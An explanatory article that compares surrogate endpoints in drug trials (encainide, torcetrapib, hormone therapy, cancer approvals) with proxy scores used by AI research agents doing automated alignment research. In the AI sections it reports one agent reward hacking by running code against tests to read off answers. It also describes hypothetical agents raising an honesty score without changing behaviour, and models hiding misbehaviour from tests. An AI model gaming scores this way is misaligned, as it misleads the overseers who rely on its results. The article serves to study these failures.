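# When automated research optimises the wrong measure: lessons from drug development for AI research agents

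## What a research pipeline optimises, and what it is meant to achieve

Research programmes in medicine and artificial intelligence (AI) often pursue goals that take years to observe, or that nobody can observe directly. Researchers therefore score candidate drugs or training methods on something they can measure sooner, and carry forward the ones that score best. This works as long as the candidates with better scores also do more to achieve the goal. When they do not, a programme can go exactly to plan and still produce something useless or harmful. Drug developers have dealt with this problem for decades. It has become pressing in AI because leading companies now delegate much of their research to AI systems, which can generate and score ideas far faster than people can.

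A well-conducted trial found that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered blood glucose, which runs too high in people with diabetes. European regulators later took the drug off the market because of its risks to the heart. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites the case as a warning against reading too much into measures like blood glucose. People take diabetes drugs to avoid heart attacks, blindness and early death, and lowering glucose is useful only to the extent that it prevents them.

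Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a more recent example from AI. The company gave nine copies of its model Claude a workspace, a shared forum and a server that scored each idea they submitted. The copies devised methods, tested them and built on one another's results, and the score rose. The score measured how much a strong model could learn from a weaker one. It was a proxy for whether people could oversee AI systems much more capable than themselves, which nobody can yet test.

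The *target* of a research programme is the outcome it exists to bring about, such as longer life for patients or a model that behaves well once deployed. A *proxy* is a quantity that researchers measure in place of the target to score and select candidates. In medicine, a proxy is usually called a *surrogate endpoint*, which is a laboratory or imaging measure that a trial uses in place of a clinical endpoint. *Informed decision‐making*, an article on the statistics of surrogates, defines a clinical endpoint as one that reflects "how a patient feels, functions or survives".

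Researchers have good reasons to use proxies, or surrogates. A trial that measures blood pressure gets a useful number from every patient within weeks, whereas one that counts heart attacks has to wait for them, and most patients will not have one during the trial. Surrogate trials are easier, faster and cheaper, mostly because they need fewer patients, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Some surrogates are also well supported, such as blood pressure, since many drugs that lower it prevent strokes and heart attacks. The case for bone density or prostate-specific antigen is much weaker. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* reports an analysis of 626 randomised trials in which 17% used a surrogate as their main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether it was valid.

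A *research agent* is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and revises its ideas based on the results. Some agents do nearly all of a researcher's job. The AI Scientist, as Clune describes it in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), comes up with ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data, writes the paper and then reviews it. Much agent research is simpler *hill-climbing*, in which the agent repeatedly changes a method and keeps each change only if the score goes up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists open-ended optimisation of defined metrics among the things AI can already do.

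When researchers repeatedly improve a method's score on one test, the method tends to fit the quirks of that test. They therefore keep a *held-out test* out of the search and use it to check whether gains carry over. For example, if agents developed a method on chat tasks, researchers might try it on mathematics problems. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and *automated alignment research* uses research agents to find or test ways of doing it.

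### Seven steps from a goal to its use

Drug development and automated alignment research differ in almost every practical detail, but they share an outline.

| Step | Drug development | Automated alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Patients avoid heart attacks and live longer | A model acts as people intend once deployed |
| Choose a proxy | Blood glucose after some months of treatment | A score on a test of the model's behaviour |
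| Generate candidates | Chemists make or collect compounds | Agents propose training methods |
| Score them | Laboratories and clinics run tests and trials | Agents train models and run the test |
| Select | The company takes the best compounds forward | Agents keep the methods that raise the score |
| Combine the evidence | A regulator weighs laboratory, animal and trial results together | The developer forms an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the model is to be safe to deploy |
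| Use the result | Doctors prescribe the drug | The company deploys a model trained with the method |

The three middle steps form a loop that may repeat thousands of times, and research agents mainly speed up this loop. People choose the target and proxy before the loop starts, and may not revisit that choice. If they choose wrongly, the error carries through every later step, even when each of those steps is done correctly. The chemists make good compounds, the trial staff measure glucose accurately, and the company picks the compound that lowers it most.

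Other accounts of AI research divide it by type of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into coming up with and prioritising ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's agents into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. These divisions suit their purpose of tracking how much of the work AI does. But neither treats choosing a measure as a separate stage, although that choice determines what the rest of the work is for.

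### How a drug reaches patients

Drug developers evaluate compounds in several stages. Researchers first screen compounds in the laboratory, often many thousands of them, for an effect on a protein or cell involved in the disease. They then test the promising ones in animals to learn whether the effect persists in a living body and at what dose the compound becomes toxic. Phase I trials test the drug in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase II trials look for the first signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, often using a surrogate measure. Phase III trials compare the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results hold up, the company applies to a regulator for approval.

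Each stage costs more per candidate than the one before, so fewer candidates enter it. The measurements also tend to get closer to the target, moving from a protein in a dish to a patient's survival. The cheap early tests, which are furthest from the target, therefore determine which compounds reach the expensive late ones.

Drug approval in the United States depends in principle on the target. *Challenges and opportunities for designing clinical trials for antibody mediated rejection*, which discusses transplant medicine, explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a reliable assessment of how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA also allows surrogates, which shorten follow-up and reduce the number of patients needed. For some surrogates with a long record, such as blood pressure, it grants ordinary approval on the surrogate alone. For others, a company can win accelerated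 approval, but it gets full approval only once it has shown an improvement in the actual endpoint. Medicine therefore has a late stage that can reveal a bad surrogate, provided somebody runs the trial.

### Noisy, invalid and gamed proxies

People who distrust a measure may have any of three complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

A proxy is noisy when repeated measurements of the same candidate give different results. Blood pressure changes from hour to hour, and a training method tried twice with different random starting points will give two different scores. Averaging repeated measurements reduces this noise. Suppose a method's true score on a test is *P*, and each run returns *P* plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The average of *n* independent runs then has a standard error of σ/√*n*, so averaging a hundred runs cuts the typical error to a tenth of that of a single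 run.

That formula does not include the target. Repetition brings the average closer to *P*, but if raising *P* does not help patients or users, the researchers are only measuring the wrong quantity more precisely. *P* is then an *invalid proxy*, meaning that improving it through the interventions being tried does not reliably improve the target. The best-known medical case is a class of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack but, according to the NIH article, more than doubled patients' risk of death.

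The words "under the interventions being tried" matter because an invalid proxy often correlates well with the outcome. Patients with a worse reading may well fare worse, but a drug that improves the reading won't necessarily help them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on surrogates in cancer trials, quotes the statisticians Fleming and DeMets: "a correlate does not a surrogate make". It observes that candidate surrogates usually hold up when researchers compare patients, but less often when they compare treatments. A surrogate is also valid only for particular uses. According to *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research*, it is useful only when researchers state the clinical endpoint, the class of intervention and the population for which the substitution is reasonable. Calling blood glucose "a valid surrogate" without stating these is therefore incomplete.

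The same problem could arise in AI research. Researchers write a test of honesty, and existing models that score higher on it also deceive users less. Agents then search for training methods that raise the score. Without breaking any rule, they find one that makes a model hedge its answers more carefully in the kind of conversation the test contains. The new score accurately reflects how the model did on the test, but the model behaves as before in other conversations.

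In gaming, by contrast, the proxy tracks the target well enough for ordinary candidates but fails for those that exploit the scoring. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*: raising a score in a way that the designers did not intend and that does not serve the target. One of Anthropic's agents, working on a task in which a model had to predict whether a piece of code was correct, found that it could run the code against some tests and read off the answer. The company caught and disqualified such entries, which is the usual remedy, along with putting the scoring out of the agents' reach. Once the cheating entries are removed, the remaining scores track the target as well as they did before.

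Gaming and invalidity can be hard to tell apart, since a long search may find an exploit that no one was looking for. One workable test is whether the designers would reject a winning entry once they saw how it works. If they would, someone or something has gamed the proxy. If they would approve the entry and the resulting drug still harms people, the proxy is invalid, and checking more closely for cheating will not help.

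A held-out test shows whether a gain depends on the particular patients or tasks used in the search. But if it measures the same proxy on new cases, it doesn't show whether improving the proxy achieves the intended outcome. A drug that lowers glucose in one group of patients will very likely lower it in the next group too, whether or not it improves their health.

Speed alone does not help either. A faster pipeline can run more repeats, which reduces noise, and try more candidates, which raises the best score found, but neither shows how closely the score tracks the target. That requires observing the target, and five-year survival takes five years to measure however productive the laboratory is. Meanwhile, unproven results accumulate faster. Suppose the first reliable evidence about the target arrives two years after a method goes into use. By then, a programme that releases one method a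 year will have about two in use, while one that releases a method every week will have about a hundred, all chosen by the same score.

Speed could still help indirectly if researchers spend the time they save on testing the proxy, or have agents do part of that testing. Anthropic suggests a roughly similar shift in alignment research, where the main bottleneck could become evaluation, meaning setting up experiments whose results people can trust, once ideas become easy to produce. A faster search loop does not bring about this shift automatically, so a company has to decide to put more effort into evaluation.

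### How far companies already rely on research agents

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, the company plans to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. This would be a large change on the seven-step outline, because agents would help choose what to pursue and perhaps how to measure it.

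For now, people still make that choice. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been below the human total. Yet very little of the agents' written output was high-level planning, and a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully. OpenAI published a further report in November. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and that the company still calls humans central to AI development.

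Anthropic's figures are broadly similar. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and collaborated on more than 90%. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (International Business Times, 2026) defines leading as completing most of a task from high-level instructions while people mainly supervise. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas the company measured.

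These numbers are themselves proxies for how much research AI does. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, Anthropic based the 26% on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then studied how staff and agents carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of automation. The grader therefore comes from the same family of models as the agents whose share it estimates. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to count but hard to interpret, because nobody knows exactly how it relates to research progress.

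Both companies intend agents to work on safety as well as capability. OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and gives this as one of its reasons for building one. KSL reports that safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the part that AI itself carried out. The company considers these figures conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability. More agents will not necessarily speed up both kinds of research equally. Chan and colleagues argue that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, as a model that hides its misbehaviour can look the same on the available tests as one that has improved.

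## Why drugs that improve a surrogate can fail patients

Encainide and flecainide more than doubled deaths among heart attack survivors. Cardiologists in the 1980s knew that survivors whose hearts produced many extra, badly timed beats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Both drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths. More than a quarter of a million Americans a year received the drugs, according to *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012).

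The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. In the NIH article, the cardiologist Michael Lauer recalls that many doctors thought it unethical to withhold drugs that so obviously worked. Enrolment began in June 1987, after an encouraging pilot study. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients first tried the drugs openly, and only those who responded were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. The investigators therefore knew before the comparison began that treatment improved the surrogate in these patients.

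In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, reported by NEJM Clinician, was 63 deaths among 755 treated patients (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), after an average of ten months. Arrhythmias caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. So the drugs suppressed a minor rhythm disturbance but made fatal arrhythmias more common, and the investigators could not explain how.

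Only a trial that compared deaths with those in a placebo group could reveal the danger. Ten months and about 1,500 patients were enough, so the drugs' makers could have found it before so many people took the drugs.

A surrogate is most trustworthy when the disease harms patients only through the surrogate and the treatment also acts only through it. DeMets, in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, reproduces the diagrams in which Thomas Fleming and David DeMets showed in 1996 how this arrangement breaks down. A simple sum captures most of their argument. Suppose a drug changes the surrogate by Δ*S*, each unit of that change alters the patient's risk by *b*, and the drug's other effects alter the risk by *d*:

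change in risk = *b* × Δ*S* + *d*

A surrogate trial measures only Δ*S*. Anyone who infers a benefit from it assumes a value for *b*, usually taken from studies of patients who did not take the drug, and assumes that *d* is close to zero.

### When the surrogate is not on the path to the outcome

If a surrogate merely accompanies the disease, *b* is zero and changing the surrogate does not help the patient. Fleming and Powers give the example of pregnant women with HIV. Women with fewer CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, are more likely to pass the infection to their babies. But the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the low cell count and the transmission. Giving interleukin-2 late in pregnancy would raise the cell count without reducing the virus, so the baby's risk would stay the same. Prostate-specific antigen has a similar weakness as a surrogate in cancer,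 because it is only a sign of the tumour that causes the symptoms and deaths.

One such mistake involved beta carotene, a plant pigment that the body converts into vitamin A. People with more of it in their blood had less lung cancer, and supplements reliably raised the blood level. A Finnish trial, reported in 1994, gave beta carotene to about half of some 29,000 male smokers, and those men developed 18% more lung cancer than the rest. DeMets lists this trial and a second, American one among the failures of surrogates. People with high natural levels probably ate better and smoked less, so the pigment was a marker of how they lived. That explains why the supplements did not help. Because they also did harm, *d* must have been above zero as well.

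Doctors could have suspected the first half of this from the start, because all the evidence for *b* came from comparing different people. But to see the harm, they had to wait for cancers to appear, which took the Finnish investigators five to eight years.

### When the drug affects one path of several

A surrogate can mislead even when it is on a causal path to the outcome, because the disease can have other paths to that outcome. Fleming and Powers describe a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines. One produced stronger antibody responses to two leading targets on the bacterium, so a company choosing by those measures would have picked it. But it prevented only 58% of cases, while the other prevented 85%. The more effective vaccine contained two additional bacterial proteins, and the immune response to them probably explains the difference, although the antibodies it produced may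 also have lasted longer.

The same gap can make a good treatment look useless. Chronic granulomatous disease is an inherited disorder in which immune cells cannot kill certain bacteria. Interferon reduced serious recurrent infections by 70% in the trial that led to its approval, but it had no detectable effect on how well patients' cells killed bacteria in the laboratory. The investigators had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the main outcome, because it would have made a trial in children smaller and shorter. If they had used it, they would have abandoned a treatment that worked.

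Errors of this second kind, in which a surrogate leads a company to drop a useful drug, are much harder to find afterwards. Researchers can count the patients harmed by a drug on the market, but a useful drug that fails an early test usually goes no further, so nobody learns what it would have done. The published record of surrogate failures therefore probably understates how often these errors happen.

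### When the drug does harm that the surrogate cannot register

Torcetrapib is the most expensive and best-documented example of a drug that improved a surrogate but failed patients. It blocks a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. This raises high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol and lowers low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, and LDL contributes to the fatty plaques that narrow arteries. In an early study of 19 patients, HDL rose by 61% in those who also took a statin, the standard drug for lowering LDL. Psaty and Lumley, in *Surrogate End Points and FDA Approval*, describe two further eight-week studies, of 162 and 174 patients, in which higher doses raised HDL more.

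The maker then ran an outcome trial before seeking approval. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) report on 15,067 patients who took a statin with or without torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25%. The investigators had planned an average of four and a half years of follow-up, according to NEJM Clinician, but stopped after a median of 550 days. Patients on torcetrapib had a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events and a 58% higher rate of death from any cause than the other patients (hazard ratios of 1.25 and 1.58).

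The lipid results allow a rough estimate of the harm that the surrogate did not capture. Trials of LDL-lowering drugs suggest that a reduction of 38 mg/dL cuts cardiovascular events by about 22%, according to the lipid researcher Kausik Ray, interviewed by Campbell (2026) in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by 19.7 mg/dL compared with placebo. The expected hazard ratio was therefore 0.78 to the power of 19.7/38, or 0.88, meaning 12% fewer events even if the extra HDL did nothing. The observed ratio was 1.25, so the drug's other effects must have multiplied the event rate by about 1.25/0.88, or 1.4. The calculation is approximate because the trials counted slightly different events, but it shows how harm through one pathway can outweigh a real benefit through another.

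Nobody has established what the other effects were. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, but patients whose pressure rose most had a lower death rate than the rest, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), which counts against blood pressure as the explanation. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt balance. Barter and colleagues found more deaths among treated patients whose potassium fell furthest or whose bicarbonate rose most. This fits a hormonal effect, though they looked for the pattern only after the trial had ended.

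The rise in blood pressure was thus a useful warning, even though it probably did not cause the deaths. It showed that the drug did more than change lipids, so *d* might not be zero. Imaging trials of 752 to 1,188 patients also found that torcetrapib did not slow the build-up of plaque, but they appeared in 2007, after the maker had dropped the drug.

Without the outcome trial, doctors might never have noticed that torcetrapib was harming patients. Psaty and Lumley calculate that it caused 12 extra cardiovascular events and three extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. High-risk patients have heart attacks anyway, so no individual doctor would have seen anything unusual, and voluntary reports of side effects would not have shown a difference of this size. At that rate, a million people taking the drug for a year would have had about 3,000 extra deaths.

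A second drug of the same type then raised doubts about HDL itself as a surrogate. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that evacetrapib also improved patients' lipids. After a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% on placebo had had a cardiovascular event. Evacetrapib did not repeat torcetrapib's harm, but improving lipids did not benefit patients either, so removing a failed drug's side effects is not enough if the surrogate is also wrong.

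Hormone replacement therapy followed a similar course over a longer period. Oestrogen combined with a progestin lowers LDL in women after the menopause, and women who took hormones had less heart disease than those who did not. The HERS trial, reported in 1998, followed 2,763 women with coronary disease for about four years. Hormones improved LDL and HDL but did not reduce heart attacks or coronary deaths. The Women's Health Initiative then assigned 16,608 women, most of them healthy, to combined hormones or placebo. Its investigators planned 8.5 years of follow-up but stopped the trial in 2002, after 5.2 years. Coronary events were 29% more frequent in the hormone group, strokes 41% more frequent, and blood clots in the lungs about twice as frequent.

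Oestrogen makes blood clot more readily, which may be the effect that the cholesterol readings had missed. The added coronary risk for an individual woman was small, about seven extra events per 10,000 women a year, so it took a large trial to detect. But HERS had given a clear warning four years earlier, and doctors had been prescribing hormones for decades before that. Comparing women who took hormones with women who did not had misled them, because the women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off to begin with.

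Data from a randomised trial can mislead in the same way. People with kidney failure often have too few red blood cells, and those with a higher haematocrit, the share of blood that red cells make up, tend to live longer. In the Normal Hematocrit trial, 1,233 patients received either a standard or a high dose of a drug that stimulates red cell production. Across both groups, the risk of death was 30% lower for each ten-point rise in the haematocrit a patient reached. The high dose raised haematocrit, but patients assigned to it had 30% more deaths and heart attacks, partly because the drug promotes clotting. Fleming and Powers use the trial to show that even a strong correlation among treated patients is not enough to establish that improving a surrogate helps them. Healthier patients may respond better to the drug, and only comparing the groups as originally assigned avoids this problem.

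A surrogate that is good for one purpose can still miss other harms, as rosiglitazone shows. The FDA approved the drug in 1999 based on its effect on glycosylated haemoglobin (HbA1c), which reflects average blood glucose over several months. Fleming and Powers class HbA1c as a validated surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys, but it does not measure a drug's effects on the heart. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* recounts that the later RECORD trial followed 4,447 patients for six years and found no cardiovascular benefit and more hospital admissions for heart failure.

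### When the effect is too small, too late or too brief

Even when a drug acts on the right pathway and does no other harm, researchers may not know how large its effect must be, when it must occur or how long it must last to help patients. For example, doctors can treat a heart attack with a drug that dissolves the clot blocking an artery. In an early trial, blood was flowing normally through the artery an hour after treatment in 51% of patients on a new drug, reteplase, and 37% of those on the established drug, alteplase. After 90 minutes, the figures were 60% and 45%. But reteplase did not reduce deaths in a later trial of 15,000 patients, where 7.43% of those on reteplase and 7.22% of those on alteplase died within 30 days.

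Reteplase's large advantage on the surrogate produced no visible advantage in survival, though the small difference in survival does not show that reteplase was worse. Fleming and Powers point out that the early trial already contained a clue. At 30 minutes, normal flow had returned in only 27% of patients on reteplase, compared with 39% on alteplase. Heart muscle dies quickly without blood, so flow in the first half-hour may have mattered more than flow at the later readings. The investigators could have seen the problem in their existing data if they had known which time to look at.

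A much larger disappointment came in September 2026, when the drug company Novartis announced that pelacarsen had failed in a trial of more than 8,300 people with cardiovascular disease. The drug lowers lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level depends mostly on a person's genes. People who inherit high levels have more heart attacks. Researchers usually give such evidence more weight than ordinary correlations, because people inherit their levels roughly at random and can't choose their genes as they choose their diets. Pelacarsen is the first drug aimed at Lp(a) to complete an outcome trial. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that it lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78%. After nearly five years, 12.3% of patients on the drug and 12.1% of those on placebo had had a heart attack, stroke or other major event.

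Specialists disagree about what went wrong. In SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026), the cardiologist Almudena Castro Conde argues that being born with high Lp(a) is very different from lowering it at 60, when plaques have already formed. On this view, *b* is real but describes the effect of lifetime exposure, not five years of treatment. Ray still believes that Lp(a) causes heart disease. He suggests that it may affect how easily plaques rupture, or that patients may need to start with a higher level or take the drug for longer to benefit. The trial gives little support to the idea that patients need a higher starting level, since even those with the highest Lp(a) did no better on the drug. Trials in younger or healthier people could still have different results.

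Pelacarsen is a more worrying case than encainide. The cardiologists of the 1980s had a correlation and a plausible explanation, whereas pelacarsen's developers had genetic evidence and a drug that strongly affected its target without obvious side effects. They had chosen well by the standards of the field, but they still could not tell from the surrogate whether patients would benefit.

### Surrogates that held up

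Blood pressure probably has the strongest record of any surrogate. In 2005 an FDA advisory committee reviewed randomised trials covering about 500,000 patients. In these trials, the drugs that lowered blood pressure more generally prevented more cardiovascular events. Researchers needed so many patients because they had to check each class of drug separately, in case one had harmful effects that the others lacked. Changes in blood pressure predicted strokes very well, heart attacks and deaths less well, and heart failure poorly.

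In HIV, viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) has been a much better surrogate than the CD4 count. The virus causes the disease, so a drug that suppresses it acts on the first step, before the disease process splits into separate paths to illness. Fleming and Powers still ranked large, lasting falls in viral load one level below a validated surrogate, among measures "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and only in some settings. The FDA accepts viral load for full approval of HIV drugs. A brief fall would justify less confidence, because the virus can become resistant and rebound.

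Ray says that lowering LDL cholesterol by five different biological routes has reduced cardiovascular events. Drugs that work in different ways are unlikely to share the same hidden benefit, so if they all help roughly in proportion to how far they lower LDL, the lower LDL is the most likely reason. In November 2026, 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reported that inclisiran, an injected LDL-lowering drug, had also reduced major cardiovascular events when added to standard treatment.

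But torcetrapib and hormone therapy lowered LDL too. The evidence therefore shows only that lowering LDL helps when all else is equal, which is a narrower claim than companies would like to make, because each new drug can have other effects. Fleming and Powers call it "bridging" when a company justifies relying on a surrogate for one class of drug by its success with another, and they treat torcetrapib as the standard warning against this.

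Ezetimibe was a test of this sort of bridging. It lowers LDL by reducing how much cholesterol the gut absorbs, whereas statins mainly reduce how much the liver makes. The FDA approved it in October 2002. In two of the main trials, which lasted 12 weeks and enrolled 892 and 827 patients, it lowered LDL by about 17% more than placebo, just above the 15% the agency generally required. By 2007, annual sales of ezetimibe and its combination with a statin had reached $5 billion. No one had yet shown that it prevented heart attacks, and the trial that could show this had begun only in January 2006.

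The evidence available in the meantime was misleading. In January 2008 the makers released the results of ENHANCE, a two-year trial in 720 patients. Adding ezetimibe to a statin lowered LDL by 58%, against 41% for the statin alone, but did not slow the thickening of artery walls in the neck. Psaty and Lumley noted that wall thickness is biologically "closer" than cholesterol to a heart attack, and worried that thousands of patients might be taking an ineffective drug instead of a higher dose of statin. As late as 2012, Fleming and Powers also saw signs in three trials that the combination increased deaths from cancer.

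The outcome trial, IMPROVE-IT, reported its results in late 2014, after following 18,144 patients for a median of six years. By the seventh year, 32.7% of those taking ezetimibe with a statin had had a major cardiovascular event, against 34.7% of those taking the statin alone, a hazard ratio of 0.94. Cancer was no more common with ezetimibe. The two groups' LDL levels had differed by about 16 mg/dL, for which Ray's rule predicts a hazard ratio of 0.90, within the trial's margin of error. The difference in LDL had therefore correctly predicted a benefit, while the measure nearer to the outcome had given a false alarm.

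That result makes it harder to recommend choosing the proxy closest to the target. A closer proxy has fewer uncertain steps between it and the target, but it can be less sensitive or capture the wrong part of the process. LDL's advantage was that researchers had already compared it with heart attacks in many trials, while they knew much less about what small changes in wall thickness meant.

Ezetimibe's eventual success does not justify how it reached patients, because for 12 years doctors could not have distinguished it from a useless drug, or perhaps from a harmful one. Psaty and Lumley thought torcetrapib's maker had done better, because its outcome trial was well under way before any approval and spared the public a dangerous drug. Regulators have not made this a general rule. In July 2026 the FDA approved enlicitide, the first pill that blocks PCSK9, a protein that keeps the liver from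 clearing LDL. Steinzor (2026), in *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years*, reports that the approval rested on two trials in which the drug lowered LDL by 56% and 59% after 24 weeks. Outcome data will come later. Injected antibodies against PCSK9 have already prevented heart attacks, so there is more reason to expect enlicitide's LDL reduction to help patients than there was for ezetimibe's, though a new molecule can still have its own side effects.

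### Cancer drugs and the confirmatory trial

Cancer medicine relies especially heavily on surrogates. Of 83 US approvals of cancer drugs between 2009 and 2014, 55 used at least one, according to *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Using Information-Theoretic Measure of Association*. The usual ones are response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, and progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer on average, but Fleming and Powers ask whether the shrinkage lengthens their lives or simply occurs in stronger patients who would have lived longer anyway.

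Bevacizumab delayed tumour growth in advanced breast cancer without clearly extending patients' lives. In a trial of 722 women, adding it to chemotherapy doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without, a difference that could easily have been chance. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2008. Further trials found smaller delays in tumour growth and again no clear gain in survival, while the drug caused serious side effects such as high blood pressure and bleeding. The FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer in 2011. Doctors could have seen the gap between the two measures in the first trial, but they could not yet tell whether a survival benefit would emerge with more patients.

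Accelerated approval depends on such confirmatory trials, and their overall record is mixed. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved in this way between 2013 and 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%), yet 29 (63%) had gained full approval. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn ten.

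More uses won full approval than had shown a benefit because the FDA often accepted another surrogate in the confirmatory trial. A drug might win initial approval on response rate and then full approval on progression-free survival, without anyone establishing that patients lived longer or felt better. A confirmatory trial could expose a bad surrogate, but in many cases it only compares one surrogate with another. Some of the drugs outside the 43% may still prolong life, but the trials may have been too small or too short to detect it, especially when patients in the comparison group later switched to the new drug.

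Evidence also suggests that surrogates generally exaggerate the benefits of treatments. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites an analysis in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome estimated benefits more than 40% larger than other trials did. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the treatments or the trials themselves, but it is consistent with the individual cases, in which a drug usually has a larger effect on what it was designed to change than on the patient's overall health.

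### Where candidates fail, and how AI-discovered drugs compare

Most drugs that fail in the later stages of testing do so because they do not work well enough in patients, despite promising results in laboratory and animal tests. *Phase II and phase III failures* (Harrison, 2016) covers drugs that failed in those phases between 2013 and 2015. Among the 174 failures for which companies gave a reason, 52% were for lack of efficacy and 24% for safety. Most of the rest were for commercial or strategic reasons. The figures are a decade old and rely on companies' own explanations, but they are consistent with the history above.

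AI-discovered drugs offer early evidence of what happens when the search for drugs improves faster than the measures that guide it. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) covers such drugs up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed Phase I, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's historical average, while four of the ten that had completed Phase II succeeded, which is about average.

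The pattern makes sense given what each phase tests. Chemists have a great deal of data on the properties that determine success in Phase I, such as whether a compound is toxic or reaches useful levels in the blood, so AI systems can learn to predict them. Success in Phase II depends on whether researchers understood the disease correctly, and a better-designed molecule cannot compensate if they did not. However, ten drugs are too few to be sure of the pattern. With four successes in ten, the true Phase II rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 70%, so the data do not rule out a large improvement. The companies may also have chosen easier or better-understood proteins, which would raise the success rates in both phases.

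Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further in development than most AI-discovered drugs. The disease is a progressive and usually fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule, so the drug's trials test the company's account of the disease as well as its chemistry. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu, Ren and colleagues gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to assess safety. They also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 ml on placebo.

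Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so chance could account for much of that difference. Forced vital capacity is itself a surrogate. For lung disease, Fleming and Powers placed it in their lowest rank, among measures of biological activity that nobody had shown to predict benefit. Regulators have since accepted it for other fibrosis drugs, partly because patients whose capacity falls quickly tend to die sooner. This comparison between patients does not show how much patients benefit when a drug raises their capacity. A Phase 3 trial of rentosertib began in September 2026.

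## How a score's validity and the size of the search decide what is selected

A simple statistical model could explain why a better search has not yet given AI-discovered drugs a clear advantage in Phase II. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) treats drug development as a search through a huge number of candidates, most of which would not work in patients. Each candidate has a score on some test and a true value, which nobody sees until much later. Across all candidates, both numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the correlation between them, ρ, is the test's *predictive validity*. The test ranks candidates perfectly if ρ is 1 and is no better than picking at random if ρ is 0. Repeating the test reduces noise but cannot raise the correlation above ρ.

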